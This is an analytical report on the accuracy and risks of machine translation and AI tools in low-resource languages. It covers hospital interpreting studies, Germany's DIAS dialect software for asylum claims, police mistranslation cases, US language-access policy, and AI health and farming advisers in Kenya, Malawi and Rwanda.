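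When a doctor speaks through a translation app, the software has to recognise the words, translate them and say them aloud, and nobody can correct the translation before the patient hears it. Doctors also say "um", change direction in mid-sentence and soften bad news. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compares the app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of this kind from recordings of real clinic visits. A researcher read the passages into Google Translate's voice mode in early 2026, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated the results back into English, and a clinician who did not know the language or whether the app or an interpreter had produced the translation marked the passages whose medical meaning was wrong.

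| Language | Google Translate, wrong out of 14 | Interpreter, wrong out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The app got a third of the passages wrong, and the interpreters 4.8%. In one case, an instruction to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". The Amharic interpreter hardly did better than the app, but the figures for single languages are rough, since each language had only 14 passages and one interpreter. The app got 14.3% of passages wrong in Spanish and Vietnamese and 42.9% in the other four languages. That gap is large enough to take seriously, though its size is uncertain.

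The app could perform worse in real use. The researcher read the passages aloud in clear English, the language that speech recognition handles best. Nobody tested the patient's side of the conversation, in which the app would have to recognise Burmese or Swahili spoken by someone in pain.

In English and Spanish, a purpose-built system comes closer to a human interpreter. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that the researchers' own university in Houston had developed. Native speakers read out scripted consultations from an ear, nose and throat clinic in both directions, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the app and certified interpreters on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers decided beforehand that a shortfall of up to 0.30 points would be acceptable, a step missing from the leaflet study. The app stayed within that margin on medical terms and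 meaning, but not on clarity (4.36 against 4.88) or fluency (3.72 against 4.86). The raters also had less confidence in using it with patients. Most of its remaining faults were misplaced pauses and flat intonation, which are tolerable in a routine check-up but not when a doctor is explaining a tumour.

### Emergency departments that went ahead

Some hospitals have adopted spoken translation without waiting for better evidence. In 2024, two emergency departments in Northern Ireland began piloting a pocket device that translates up to 108 languages, according to the Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024). The number of supported languages does not show how well the device works in each one.

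St James's Hospital in Dublin, the largest acute hospital in Ireland, booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025. *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters* (Mc Donagh, 2026) reports that the hospital asked IT companies in July 2026 to quote for a translation tool that staff could use immediately in urgent cases and for quick questions in short appointments. The hospital listed the quality of translation in a medical context as an essential requirement. In December, Emerson (2026) called AI translation a good news story in *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column, and argued that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

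The argument is reasonable about time pressure, but it does not carry over to other languages. Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish made up 70% of the bookings at St James's, and none of them is a low-resource language. A tool that does very well in Dublin could still fail most Somali patients in Minneapolis. Emergency questions are also often short and predictable ("Where does it hurt?"), so success with them would not show that the tool can handle a long conversation about consent to surgery.

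Monash Health in Melbourne is trialling a real-time translator with the company Heidi, starting with 10 commonly spoken languages (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). About 45% of its patients speak a language other than English at home. Limiting the number of languages makes it feasible to evaluate the translator in each one, but patients who speak other languages will still depend on interpreters.

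### The American review rule

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rules that implement it require a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical medical documents. Anyaegbuna and colleagues described this requirement as current in March 2026, as did Wu and colleagues in April.

In a letter of October 2024, the health department said that in emergencies, when there is no time for a review, staff may use a machine translation first, provided that a qualified translator checks it "as soon as practicable". By then the patient may be at home with the wrong instructions, so the check protects the patient only if someone phones to correct them.

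The rule covers written text. Its reasoning does not apply to speech, because an interpreter who listened to every sentence to check the app could interpret the conversation instead.

For written translation, the review rule is hardest to follow in languages that AI translates badly. Reviewers are easiest to find in Spanish, where AI made no more errors per section than professionals did. They are scarce in languages such as Somali, where nearly every section had a serious error. A hospital that follows the rule may have no translation to give a Somali speaker right away, while a doctor who ignores it gives that patient a translation that probably contains a serious error. In a survey the American Medical Association published in February 2025, 57% of doctors said they were using AI translation or planned to within a year.

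Anyaegbuna and colleagues ask whether rules based on measured performance would balance quality and access better, but they say their data cannot justify relaxing human review. Spanish would probably be the first language to qualify under such rules. Exempting Spanish from review would save money that a hospital could spend on Somali translators, but it would not increase the number of Somali translators available, and Spanish translators cannot check Somali.

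### A relative, or nobody

Comparing software with a trained interpreter overstates the service hospitals usually provide, because many patients who need an interpreter never get one. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies from English-speaking countries. Professional interpreters took part in 29% of the visits in which a patient needed one (95% confidence interval 20% to 38%). The share was 49% for children and 16% for adults, and one Canadian department used interpreters in 0.3% of cases. The studies span 1997 to 2025 and show no sign of improvement over time. Most came from teaching hospitals, which may have better interpreting services, so the true share could be lower.

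Written help is rarer than spoken help. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Imperial College London reports that patients in north-west London often get this information in English or through informal, unverified translation. *Breaking the language barrier*, a study of Tallaght University Hospital in Dublin, reports that Irish hospitals often rely on untrained relatives, friends or Google Translate.

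Relatives know the patient and can tell when he has misunderstood. But Feinberg and colleagues cite evidence that relatives and untrained staff make more errors with medical consequences than professional interpreters do. A husband is also the wrong person to interpret when a nurse asks his wife about violence at home. An app might be safer in that situation despite its errors, though the studies of spoken translation described here compared apps with trained interpreters, not relatives.

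### A leaflet and a dose

Whether an imperfect translation is better than none depends on the error rate and on what an error would do. Let e be the chance that the translation misleads the patient, B the benefit of a correct translation compared with none, and H the harm of a misleading one compared with none. Handing it out does more good than harm if

(1 − e) × B > e × H, which means e < B / (B + H)

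A general leaflet about a child's cold might advise rest, fluids and a return visit if the fever lasts. If a sentence is garbled, the parents will usually be about as well off as they would have been without the leaflet. Even if an error did as much harm as a correct leaflet does good, the translation would be worth giving as long as the error rate e was below 50%. At the rates measured in 2024 and 2025, ChatGPT-4's translation into Haitian Creole (33%) would meet this threshold, but AI translation into Somali (92%) would not.

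People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. A patient whose prescription isn't translated would probably ask a pharmacist or miss the first tablet, which does little harm. If a wrong instruction is 50 times as harmful as a correct one is helpful, AI translation is worth using only if fewer than 1 in 51 instructions, or about 2%, are wrong. To be reasonably sure of that, the hospital would need to check about 150 dosing instructions translated into the patient's language and find no dangerous errors.

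The weights are invented, and they change with the drug. Someone who goes home with insulin and no instructions is also in danger, so B is larger, and a hospital could accept a higher error rate if it had no other way to explain the dose. Hospitals usually have another way. Taira and colleagues advise staff to give the patient the English instructions, have an interpreter go through them by phone, and then ask the patient to repeat them back. This takes a few minutes for a single dose, and the software can translate the leaflet about the illness.

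## Asylum and policing: translation and dialect software in Germany and the United States

An asylum seeker whose statement a machine has mistranslated may learn of the mistake only when an officer accuses them of contradicting themselves. Many asylum seekers have no lawyer, cannot read the language of their own file and have little time to appeal, so they struggle to notice or dispute errors. Germany's asylum office uses software to help check where applicants come from. In the United States, machine translation has been used in asylum cases mainly by applicants and the people who help them, and since 2025 the Justice Department has recommended it to federal agencies.

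### Describing a picture over the phone

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a dialect identification program called DIAS since 2017. According to *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the German law blog Verfassungsblog, the office uses it for applicants over 14 who have no identity papers or whose papers look forged, usually when they file their claim. A member of staff dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software compares the sounds of the recording, and to some extent its grammar, with statistical models of the dialects it covers.

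The dialect software used by Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) estimates the probability that an applicant is speaking each of several dialects, rather than naming a country of origin. A report might give 85% for Gulf Arabic, 10% for Levantine and 5% for Maghrebi, the Arabic of north-west Africa. The officer then considers where people speak the most likely dialect and whether that fits the applicant's account. Since a 2022 update, the report has gone into the applicant's file automatically, according to BAMF's staff guide, *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022).

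Dialects can cross national borders, however. Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, reports an asylum official's example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border. People on both sides speak the same dialect, so even software that identified it perfectly could not determine which side a speaker came from. The distinction mattered because Germany was then granting protection to nearly all Syrians but treated Jordan as safe.

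### The error rates the government does not call error rates

Members of parliament from the Left party have repeatedly asked how often DIAS is wrong. The federal government answered in August 2022, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, that no error rate in that sense exists, because the results are only an indication of origin and have no value as evidence. It did give recognition rates from its own tests:

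| Language | Training recordings | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (five dialects) | 13,441 | 80% until 2020, then 85% |
| Farsi and Dari | 1,759 and 614 | 73% |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

A recognition rate of 73% means the software gets 27% of test recordings wrong. For Arabic, the rate had risen to 87% by November 2023, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Members of parliament had asked for figures for each dialect, but the government gave a single figure for all five.

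DIAS covered only Arabic until the end of July 2022, when the office added Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, and Farsi, the Persian of Iran. Staff used it 7,808 times in the first half of that year, almost 22,000 times in the second half, and 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. The new languages probably explain much of this increase, although asylum applications were also rising. The office thus extended the tool to many more people, but the tool made about twice as many mistakes in the new languages as in Arabic.

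It then stopped using the Pashto model in April 2023. The reason is not clear from the published figures, since Pashto had a higher recognition rate than Farsi and Dari and almost nine times as many recordings as Dari. The government was planning a Kurdish model in 2022, but Kurdish is still not on the list of languages in 2026.

In most public services, poor language coverage leaves some people without help. The dialect software DIAS is used to check people, so those who speak a language it does not cover are not exposed to its mistakes. An Afghan who speaks Dari may get a report that contradicts their account, while one who speaks Pashto no longer faces that risk.

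Dari and Farsi are closely related, and confusing them can have serious consequences because Afghan and Iranian applicants have different chances of protection. In 2025 the office granted protection to 78.9% of Afghans whose claims it decided on their merits, compared with 26.8% of Iranians, according to the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). Many Afghans have lived in Iran for years and picked up Iranian speech. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplied most of the training data, is sceptical that a machine can learn to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he says he is no expert on Persian languages.

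### How many truthful people the software contradicts

Let t be the share of applicants who tell the truth about their origin, and e the software's error rate. Out of 1,000 applicants, the software contradicts 1,000 × t × e truthful people. If it is equally accurate with people who lie, it also contradicts 1,000 × (1 − t) × (1 − e) people who lie.

| Truthful applicants | Error rate | Truthful people contradicted | Untruthful people contradicted | Truthful share of those contradicted |
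|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% (Arabic) | 117 | 87 | 57% |
| 90% | 27% (Farsi and Dari) | 243 | 73 | 77% |
| 50% | 13% (Arabic) | 65 | 435 | 13% |
| 50% | 27% (Farsi and Dari) | 135 | 365 | 27% |

When truthful applicants far outnumber liars, even a fairly accurate test can contradict more truthful applicants than liars. In the first row, a contradicted applicant is 43% likely to be lying, but an officer who knows only that the software is 87% accurate could easily assume the figure is 87%.

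The share of truthful applicants, t, is unknown, but the government's data allows a rough estimate. In the first half of 2022, when DIAS covered only Arabic and recognised about 85% of recordings, 23.7% of its reports did not support the applicant's claim. If errors and lies explain all of these, then 0.15t + 0.85(1 − t) = 0.237, which gives t ≈ 0.88. For every 1,000 applicants, the reports would not have supported the claims of about 131 truthful people and 106 untruthful ones. Across all 7,808 recordings from those six months, that is roughly 1,000 truthful people.

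The estimate assumes that everyone who lies speaks a dialect from somewhere else, which is untrue of a Jordanian who claims to be Syrian. It also assumes that errors are equally common in every group, but the results by nationality suggest otherwise. The table shows the share of reports that did not support the applicant's claim:

| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
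| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |

If the software had misjudged 15% of truthful Moroccans, it would have contradicted far more than 3% of them. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in other groups, where the rate is above 15%. DIAS has no separate model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, so it has to match these speakers to another dialect, such as Egyptian or Gulf, or report the dialect as unknown. That could explain the high shares for Sudan and Yemen, but not for Egypt, whose dialect it covers.

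False claims are another possible explanation, particularly for Syria, because a Syrian passport was very valuable to an applicant. They less convincingly explain the rise among Yemenis, from about one in eleven to almost three in four within months. The office first trained the models itself in 2021, and a change in the software or in how officers read its reports could have caused the rise. The number of Yemenis was small, fewer than 200 in the half-year, but a linguist could have listened to all their recordings to find out.

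### One clue among several

BAMF's main defence is that a person decides each case and the report is only one clue. The officer uses it to prepare questions for the asylum interview. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, if the report contradicts the applicant, the officer must raise this and the applicant can respond. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases commission a linguist, who works from a new recording. The government does not count how often this happens.

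The other clues are often missing. In the first half of 2023, the software that assesses whether an applicant's name is common in the claimed country gave no usable indication in 49% of cases. Data from applicants' phones was unusable in 73% of cases. DIAS always produces probabilities. For a person without papers, its report may be the only technical evidence in the file, and an officer is then likely to treat it as more than "one clue among several".

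Staff also receive little help in judging the software's results. Verfassungsblog reports that BAMF cannot say precisely how much the result counts in the final decision, and that it does not train staff specifically in the tendency to trust automated output too much. Training documents that Mrkaja cites contain no instructions for interpreting the results. Nicolas Chevreux, an adviser at the welfare organisation AWO whose clients are mostly Afghans, told Mrkaja that Vietnamese had appeared in some of the analyses. An officer would presumably ignore such a result, but is less likely to question a report that an Afghan speaks Iranian Farsi, because it looks plausible.

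Stephan Scheel, a sociologist who interviewed BAMF staff, found that they sometimes use phone data from another program to intimidate applicants in interviews and lead them into contradictions. The finding concerns phone data, not dialect software, and anonymous interviews cannot show how common the practice is. But the finding means that having a person in charge does not guarantee a fair hearing for someone whom the software has wrongly contradicted.

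Judges can correct some of the officers' mistakes. In 2024, by the Left party's calculation, asylum seekers won 18% of the appeals that courts decided on their merits. The figure was 53% for Afghans and 47.1% for Iranians. These figures show that officers' decisions are often wrong for the two nationalities most likely to speak the languages DIAS handles worst. They are not evidence against DIAS, because judges and officers can disagree about conditions in Afghanistan as well as about an applicant's origin.

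The best argument for the software is that human experts may be no better. Tobias Bocklet, whose university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS for BAMF, said in June 2024 that the software identified 86% of dialects correctly and experts just under 77%. If so, replacing the software with linguists would contradict more truthful people. But the university had still not published its evaluation two years later, so outsiders cannot check whether the experts worked from the same two-minute phone recordings or the much longer ones that linguists usually get. Monika Schmid, a linguist at the University of Essex, said in IBTimes UK's *Germany to use speech recognition software to trace origin of refugees* that humans and machines can both easily be wrong, but humans are probably better at realising it.

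### Too many cases and too few staff

Germany had employed linguists to check claims of origin since the 1990s, according to DW's *Speech software to test refugees' claims of origin* (2017), and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees wanted to automate the work. Close to 60% of the refugees who had arrived the year before lacked the required identity papers, so checking them all by hand would have taken many linguists. In 2021, the office's dialect recognition software, DIAS, cost about €831,000 for 15,052 recordings, or €55 each.

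At the software's launch, officials also cited Franco A., a German soldier who had passed himself off as a Syrian refugee while speaking French. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* quotes the government's refugee commissioner as saying that the software would have caught him. An interpreter could also have caught him, at no extra cost, by asking why a man who said he was from Damascus spoke French.

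The German government still gives caseload as its reason for using more AI. In August 2026 it sent the upper house a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which cites steadily rising applications and rules out hiring more staff because of the budget and a shortage of skilled workers. The bill would allow authorities to train AI systems on personal data from asylum files, partly so that the systems learn the conditions for deciding a claim. Officials would still make every decision, and the authorities would have to prevent discriminatory algorithms.

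Asylum requests fell from 213,499 in 2024 to 111,814 in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Registration of the asylum application*. The bill also covers visas and residence permits, which may well be increasing, and the asylum office may have old cases to clear. But this drop weakens the argument that the office has no time to check more carefully the applicants whose stated origin doesn't match the DIAS result.

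### Who can take the office to court

In 2021 three asylum seekers, working with the civil rights organisation GFF, challenged BAMF's practice of searching phones. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the office had acted unlawfully because it had not first considered less intrusive methods. The government then changed the law. The office still copies phone data when people register, but analyses it later, if other methods fail.

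No similar case about DIAS was pending in June 2026, though this is weak evidence that applicants have no grounds for complaint. They know that the office has recorded them, but they cannot find out how the software reached its result or how much the officer relied on it, and a court challenge would have to show both. A researcher who asked BAMF detailed questions under Germany's freedom of information law also got short, evasive answers.

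### A greeting and two traffic stops

Police have also trusted machine translation without checking it. In October 2017 a Palestinian builder in the West Bank posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at work, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police, who knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, arrested him and questioned him for several hours. Facebook apologised. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, retells press reports from the time, according to which no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest.

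Arabic is widely spoken, and any Arabic speaker could have quickly cleared the man. His case shows a failure to check the software's output more than a lack of training data.

In 2017 a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora for permission to search his car. The Spanish version, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. In 2018 a federal court excluded the drugs as evidence because he had not clearly consented. Translating the Spanish back into English gave "Can I find the car?", so doing this at the roadside would have revealed the problem.

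In the other case, a Pennsylvania trooper used a translation app to question a Spanish speaker, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passing his phone back and forth, although the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car. The app translated one answer as nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. In 2021 an appeals court upheld the decision to exclude the evidence. Both defendants spoke one of the languages that AI translates best and could have a judge examine the app's exact words, but an asylum seeker may have neither advantage.

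### "I" becomes "we" in an Afghan asylum claim

Asylum applicants in the United States must file their claims in English. Many cannot afford a translator, so they or their helpers use a translation app. American law lets officials doubt an applicant's credibility because of an inconsistency that has little to do with the main claim, so a mistranslated date or pronoun can do as much damage as a mistranslated account of the persecution.

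Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators that had worked on more than 13,000 asylum applications by 2023, reported most of the documented failures. Its *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a case in which a machine changed every "I" in an Afghan woman's sworn statement to "we", and the authorities rejected her claim. As in the mock police interviews in Yorkshire accents, the sentences with the wrong pronoun still read fluently. Another client described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a common informal way of saying "my father", so a literal translation would turn domestic violence into a workplace dispute.

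The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) describes AI translations that turned names into months of the year, gave wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. The Taipei Times (2023) version of the same news agency report includes one translator's estimate that 40% of Afghan cases had such problems. It also describes lawyers who missed a crucial detail of a woman's abuse because their app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

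This evidence is anecdotal. The 40% is one person's impression of the cases that reached Respond, a group people turn to when translation has gone wrong. Respond also supplies human translators, so it has an interest in showing that machine translation fails. AI Incident Database's *Dari-speaking asylum seekers* records a Pashto speaker whose claim an agency denied over a discrepancy between the oral and written accounts, "allegedly" because of a translation error. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* also mentions at least one rejected Afghan claim. Both reports could well be describing the woman's case.

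*Lost in AI mistranslation*, Respond Crisis Translation's 2025 test of language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, states that mistranslations often lead to asylum denials. The errors are plausible, because AI translates languages with little data much worse. Their effect on decisions is much less certain, because an officer may have had other reasons to refuse a claim. Measuring that effect would require comparing the outcomes of similar claims translated by humans and by machines.

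Immigration officers use machine translation too, including with unaccompanied children. In 2023 the government's border app, CBP One, worked in English, Spanish and in some cases Haitian Creole. Respond told PBS that it had received reports of mistakes in the Creole version, which it blamed on the use of machine translation alone. The app thus left out most languages and, if the reports were right, served Creole speakers worse than others. Firm evidence is lacking about which tools immigration officers use in 2026, and in which languages. OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions on migration and asylum in March 2023, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but the ban does not establish whether officers comply.

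Going without translation can be worse than relying on software. Respond describes Carlos, an asylum seeker from Brazil who spent months in US custody without language help or proper medical care. He speaks Portuguese, which has good translation software and many interpreters, so poor language coverage cannot explain why nobody helped him.

### English as the official language

On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked President Clinton's order requiring federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In April the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on how organisations with federal funding should decide what language help to provide. They had to weigh how many people needed it, how often they came, how important the service was and what resources were available, according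 to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set out a new policy on multilingual government services in a memo on 14 July 2025. The Justice Department announced that it would lead an effort to minimise "non-essential multilingual services" across the government. Under the policy, agencies should consider offering services only in English where the law allows it, and use AI and machine translation where they still need to translate. The memo describes such tools as "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025).

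The 2002 factors did not mention software, but an agency applying them would have put the most effort into its most important services. The 2025 memo recommends AI mainly to save money. Cost is a poor guide to where AI is safe to use, because software is cheap in every language but much less accurate in some. An agency following this advice for both Spanish and Pashto would save more on each Pashto page, because human translators are scarce, but it would make more mistakes in Pashto too.

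The Justice Department suspended lep.gov, its language access website, until it had new guidance, according to its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). It promised the guidance within 180 days, or by 10 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Members of Congress who oppose the order put the number of people with limited English at more than 25.7 million, according to *Language Access Rollbacks*, a summary from Rep. Judy Chu's office.

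The July guidance also makes English-only rules harder to challenge. A person who claims that an agency's rule amounts to illegal discrimination must now show that the agency intended to discriminate, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Guidance Directs Federal Agencies to Minimize Multilingual Services* (2025). If an agency drops Pashto and cites cost, a Pashto speaker would have to prove that it had a discriminatory reason.

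## Health and farming advice in African languages

Many farmers in Malawi have no expert to phone for advice, whereas Germany's asylum office could employ linguists instead of using dialect software and an American hospital can phone an interpreter. About 13% of Malawian farmers regularly get advice from trained agricultural officers, according to an International Food Policy Research Institute estimate cited by the magazine D+C. Partly because of such shortages, organisations in several African countries have introduced AI advisers in languages with little training data. Most are donor-funded charities that work with a ministry and rely on a nurse or a local farming agent to catch the software's mistakes.

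### How errors multiply

When a farmer asks a question aloud in Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, software may have to turn the speech into text, translate it into English, write an answer and translate the answer back. Each step uses the previous step's output, including any mistakes.

Suppose each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the software transcribes 100 incorrectly, mistranslates 90 of the other 900, and answers 81 of the remaining 810 incorrectly. That leaves 729 correct answers, or about 73%. If the translation back into Chichewa is also 90% accurate, farmers get correct answers to only about 656 questions.

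Errors are rarely independent. A strong dialect or the name of an unusual pest may cause errors at every step. If all the errors in the first three steps fell on the same questions, 90% of the answers would be right, compared with 70% if no question suffered more than one error. A language model can also correct some transcription errors by using the rest of the sentence to work out what the farmer said, but if it guesses wrong, the farmer gets a fluent answer to a question he did not ask.

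### Text messages to mothers in Kenya

Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, runs a service called PROMPTS that works by text message, so it needs no speech recognition. According to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, women sign up at public clinics or through a community health worker and choose Swahili, English or Twi, a language of Ghana. PROMPTS then sends them advice during pregnancy and after the birth, and they can text questions back.

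IDRC, a Canadian government agency that helped fund the work, reports that the questions soon passed 1,000 a day. In 2019 Jacaranda added a program that sorted them by urgency and sent pre-written replies. In 2024 it completed UlizaLlama, a language model for health questions in Swahili built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, according to the news site Context. A model that reads and writes Swahili needs no translation into English and back. Generated replies bring a new risk, though, because they may contain mistakes that nobody has seen, whereas staff can check pre-written replies before anyone receives them.

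The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds Jacaranda, says that PROMPTS now receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. AI answers about 70% of them by itself, and the urgent or complicated 30% go to about a dozen trained nurses. That is 250 to 300 questions per nurse per day, which would leave less than two minutes for each question in an eight-hour shift.

The nurses can only help with the messages that reach them. Jacaranda's director of technology, Jay Patel, told the foundation that the software identifies the type and urgency of a question with 90–93% accuracy. At 10,000 questions a day, it would misclassify 700 to 1,000. Many of these mistakes are probably harmless, such as filing a question about diet under vaccination, but treating a message about heavy bleeding as routine is dangerous. An overall accuracy figure does not show how often that happens. If 5% of messages were urgent, a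 program that labelled every message routine would be 95% accurate and miss every emergency. Jacaranda could address this concern by publishing the share of urgent messages that the software fails to pass on.

Mothers enrolled in PROMPTS are 20% more likely to complete the recommended four or more prenatal visits, according to the foundation, and 1.85 times as likely to use family planning services after giving birth. These results are for the whole service, including the regular messages and the nurses. They are a good reason to run the service, but they don't show that the AI's Swahili answers are correct.

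### A farm adviser on WhatsApp

Ulangizi ("advisor" in Chichewa) uses the full chain. Opportunity International, a charity that supports small loans and training for poor people, developed it with Malawi's agriculture ministry and Gooey.AI, a company that links AI models into working services. NVIDIA's *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers*, an article by the maker of the chips it runs on, describes the steps:

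1. A farmer sends a question on WhatsApp as text, a voice note or a photograph.
2. A speech recogniser, such as Meta's MMS or a fine-tuned version of Whisper, transcribes a voice note, and the system translates it into English. Photographs go to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
3. A search program finds relevant passages in the ministry's 450-page farming manual.
4. A language model uses them to write an answer in English or Chichewa, with citations, and the system returns it as text or audio.

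Using the ministry's manual makes the model less likely to invent advice, and readers can follow the citations. But the citations only show where the advice came from. If the speech recogniser mishears the crop, the farmer may get accurate, cited instructions for the wrong one. Around 30% of Malawians cannot read or write, so many farmers could not check the source.

Opportunity International tested the Ulangizi chatbot from February to April 2024 with about 150 people, mostly its farmer support agents. The charity trains these experienced local farmers and gives them smartphones, since most of their neighbours have none. Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that users asked 4,000 questions, which cost about $300 to process, and that the chatbot answered 84% of them. A second program counted the answers, so the 84%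 shows how often the chatbot replied, not how often it was right.

In the survey, 95% of users found the answers accurate. Government farming officers, who know more about agriculture than the charity's agents, gave lower ratings, and Opportunity International says accuracy needs deeper study. Its director in Malawi, Richard Chongo, calls the agents the "human in the loop" in The Star's *How AI is helping some small-scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025), a news agency report. One agent, Patrick Napanja, told the agency that he used to struggle to answer some questions and now uses the app. An agent who asks the chatbot because he doesn't know the answer would have difficulty noticing a wrong one. PROMPTS has a stronger check because its nurses could answer the questions themselves.

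The pilot gives mixed evidence on how much poor coverage of Chichewa matters. Voice was the weakest feature, and 65% of the suggestions for improvement were about it. Yet 75% of those who mostly used Chichewa were likely to recommend the tool, compared with 41% of the others. People comfortable in English can find farming advice elsewhere, so they may be harder to please. Half the users were still asking questions a month after training, and 30% after three months.

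Companies that supply the technology describe the service more favourably. Microsoft says that Ulangizi answers farmers "immediately and accurately", and NVIDIA says the service has cut the wait for advice from days to seconds. In The Star's report, Napanja says he spends most of his hour-long village meetings waiting for answers to load, and he walks up nearby hills to find a signal.

Africanews reported in September 2025 that about 180,000 rural households were using the chatbot. Each agent serves 150 to 200 farmers, so reaching that many households would take 900 to 1,200 agents. The figure therefore probably includes everyone the agents serve, even people who have never asked the chatbot anything. Gooey.AI regularly replaces the speech and language models behind the service with newer ones. This has probably improved the service since 2024, but it also makes the pilot's results out of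 date.

### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

The most careful test of AI advice in an African language comes from Rwanda, where community health workers with limited clinical training provide basic care. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 of these workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Software from the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda transcribed the recordings, and linguists corrected the transcripts. Software then translated the corrected transcripts into English, and the linguists corrected the translations.

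The choice of translation software made a large difference. The researchers used Digital Umuganda's own translator for the first 2,784 questions, and the linguists left only 586 of the translations (21%) unchanged. After the researchers switched to GPT-4o, the linguists left 2,711 of the remaining 2,825 (96%) unchanged. Some of the earlier corrections may have been minor, and the linguists may have become less strict with practice. Even so, a service using the first translator without linguists would have passed on text that needed editing about four times in five.

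Rwandan doctors and nurses and five language models answered the questions. Six senior doctors then rated a random sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as missing information and possible harm. In English, Google's Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The researchers also gave the models 105 other questions in Kinyarwanda and asked for answers in Kinyarwanda. Meditron, an open-weight medical model, produced no usable answers. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians.

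The models' longer answers probably helped them. General practitioners lost most on omitted information, scoring 3.38, but did well at leaving out irrelevant content. However, in a follow-up study, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found that the human evaluators favoured long answers only slightly and tended to prefer answers written by people. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the models' lead.

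The result is strong evidence that models can answer clearly written questions in Kinyarwanda as well as English, but much weaker evidence that they would work in a live phone service. The health workers were trained for a day in how to describe a case and told to record in a quiet place. Nurses still rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, some because they were inaudible or lacked essential details. Linguists also removed speech and translation errors before the questions were given to the models. A live service would have to handle unclear recordings, missing details, and speech and translation errors itself, unless linguists checked every question during the call.

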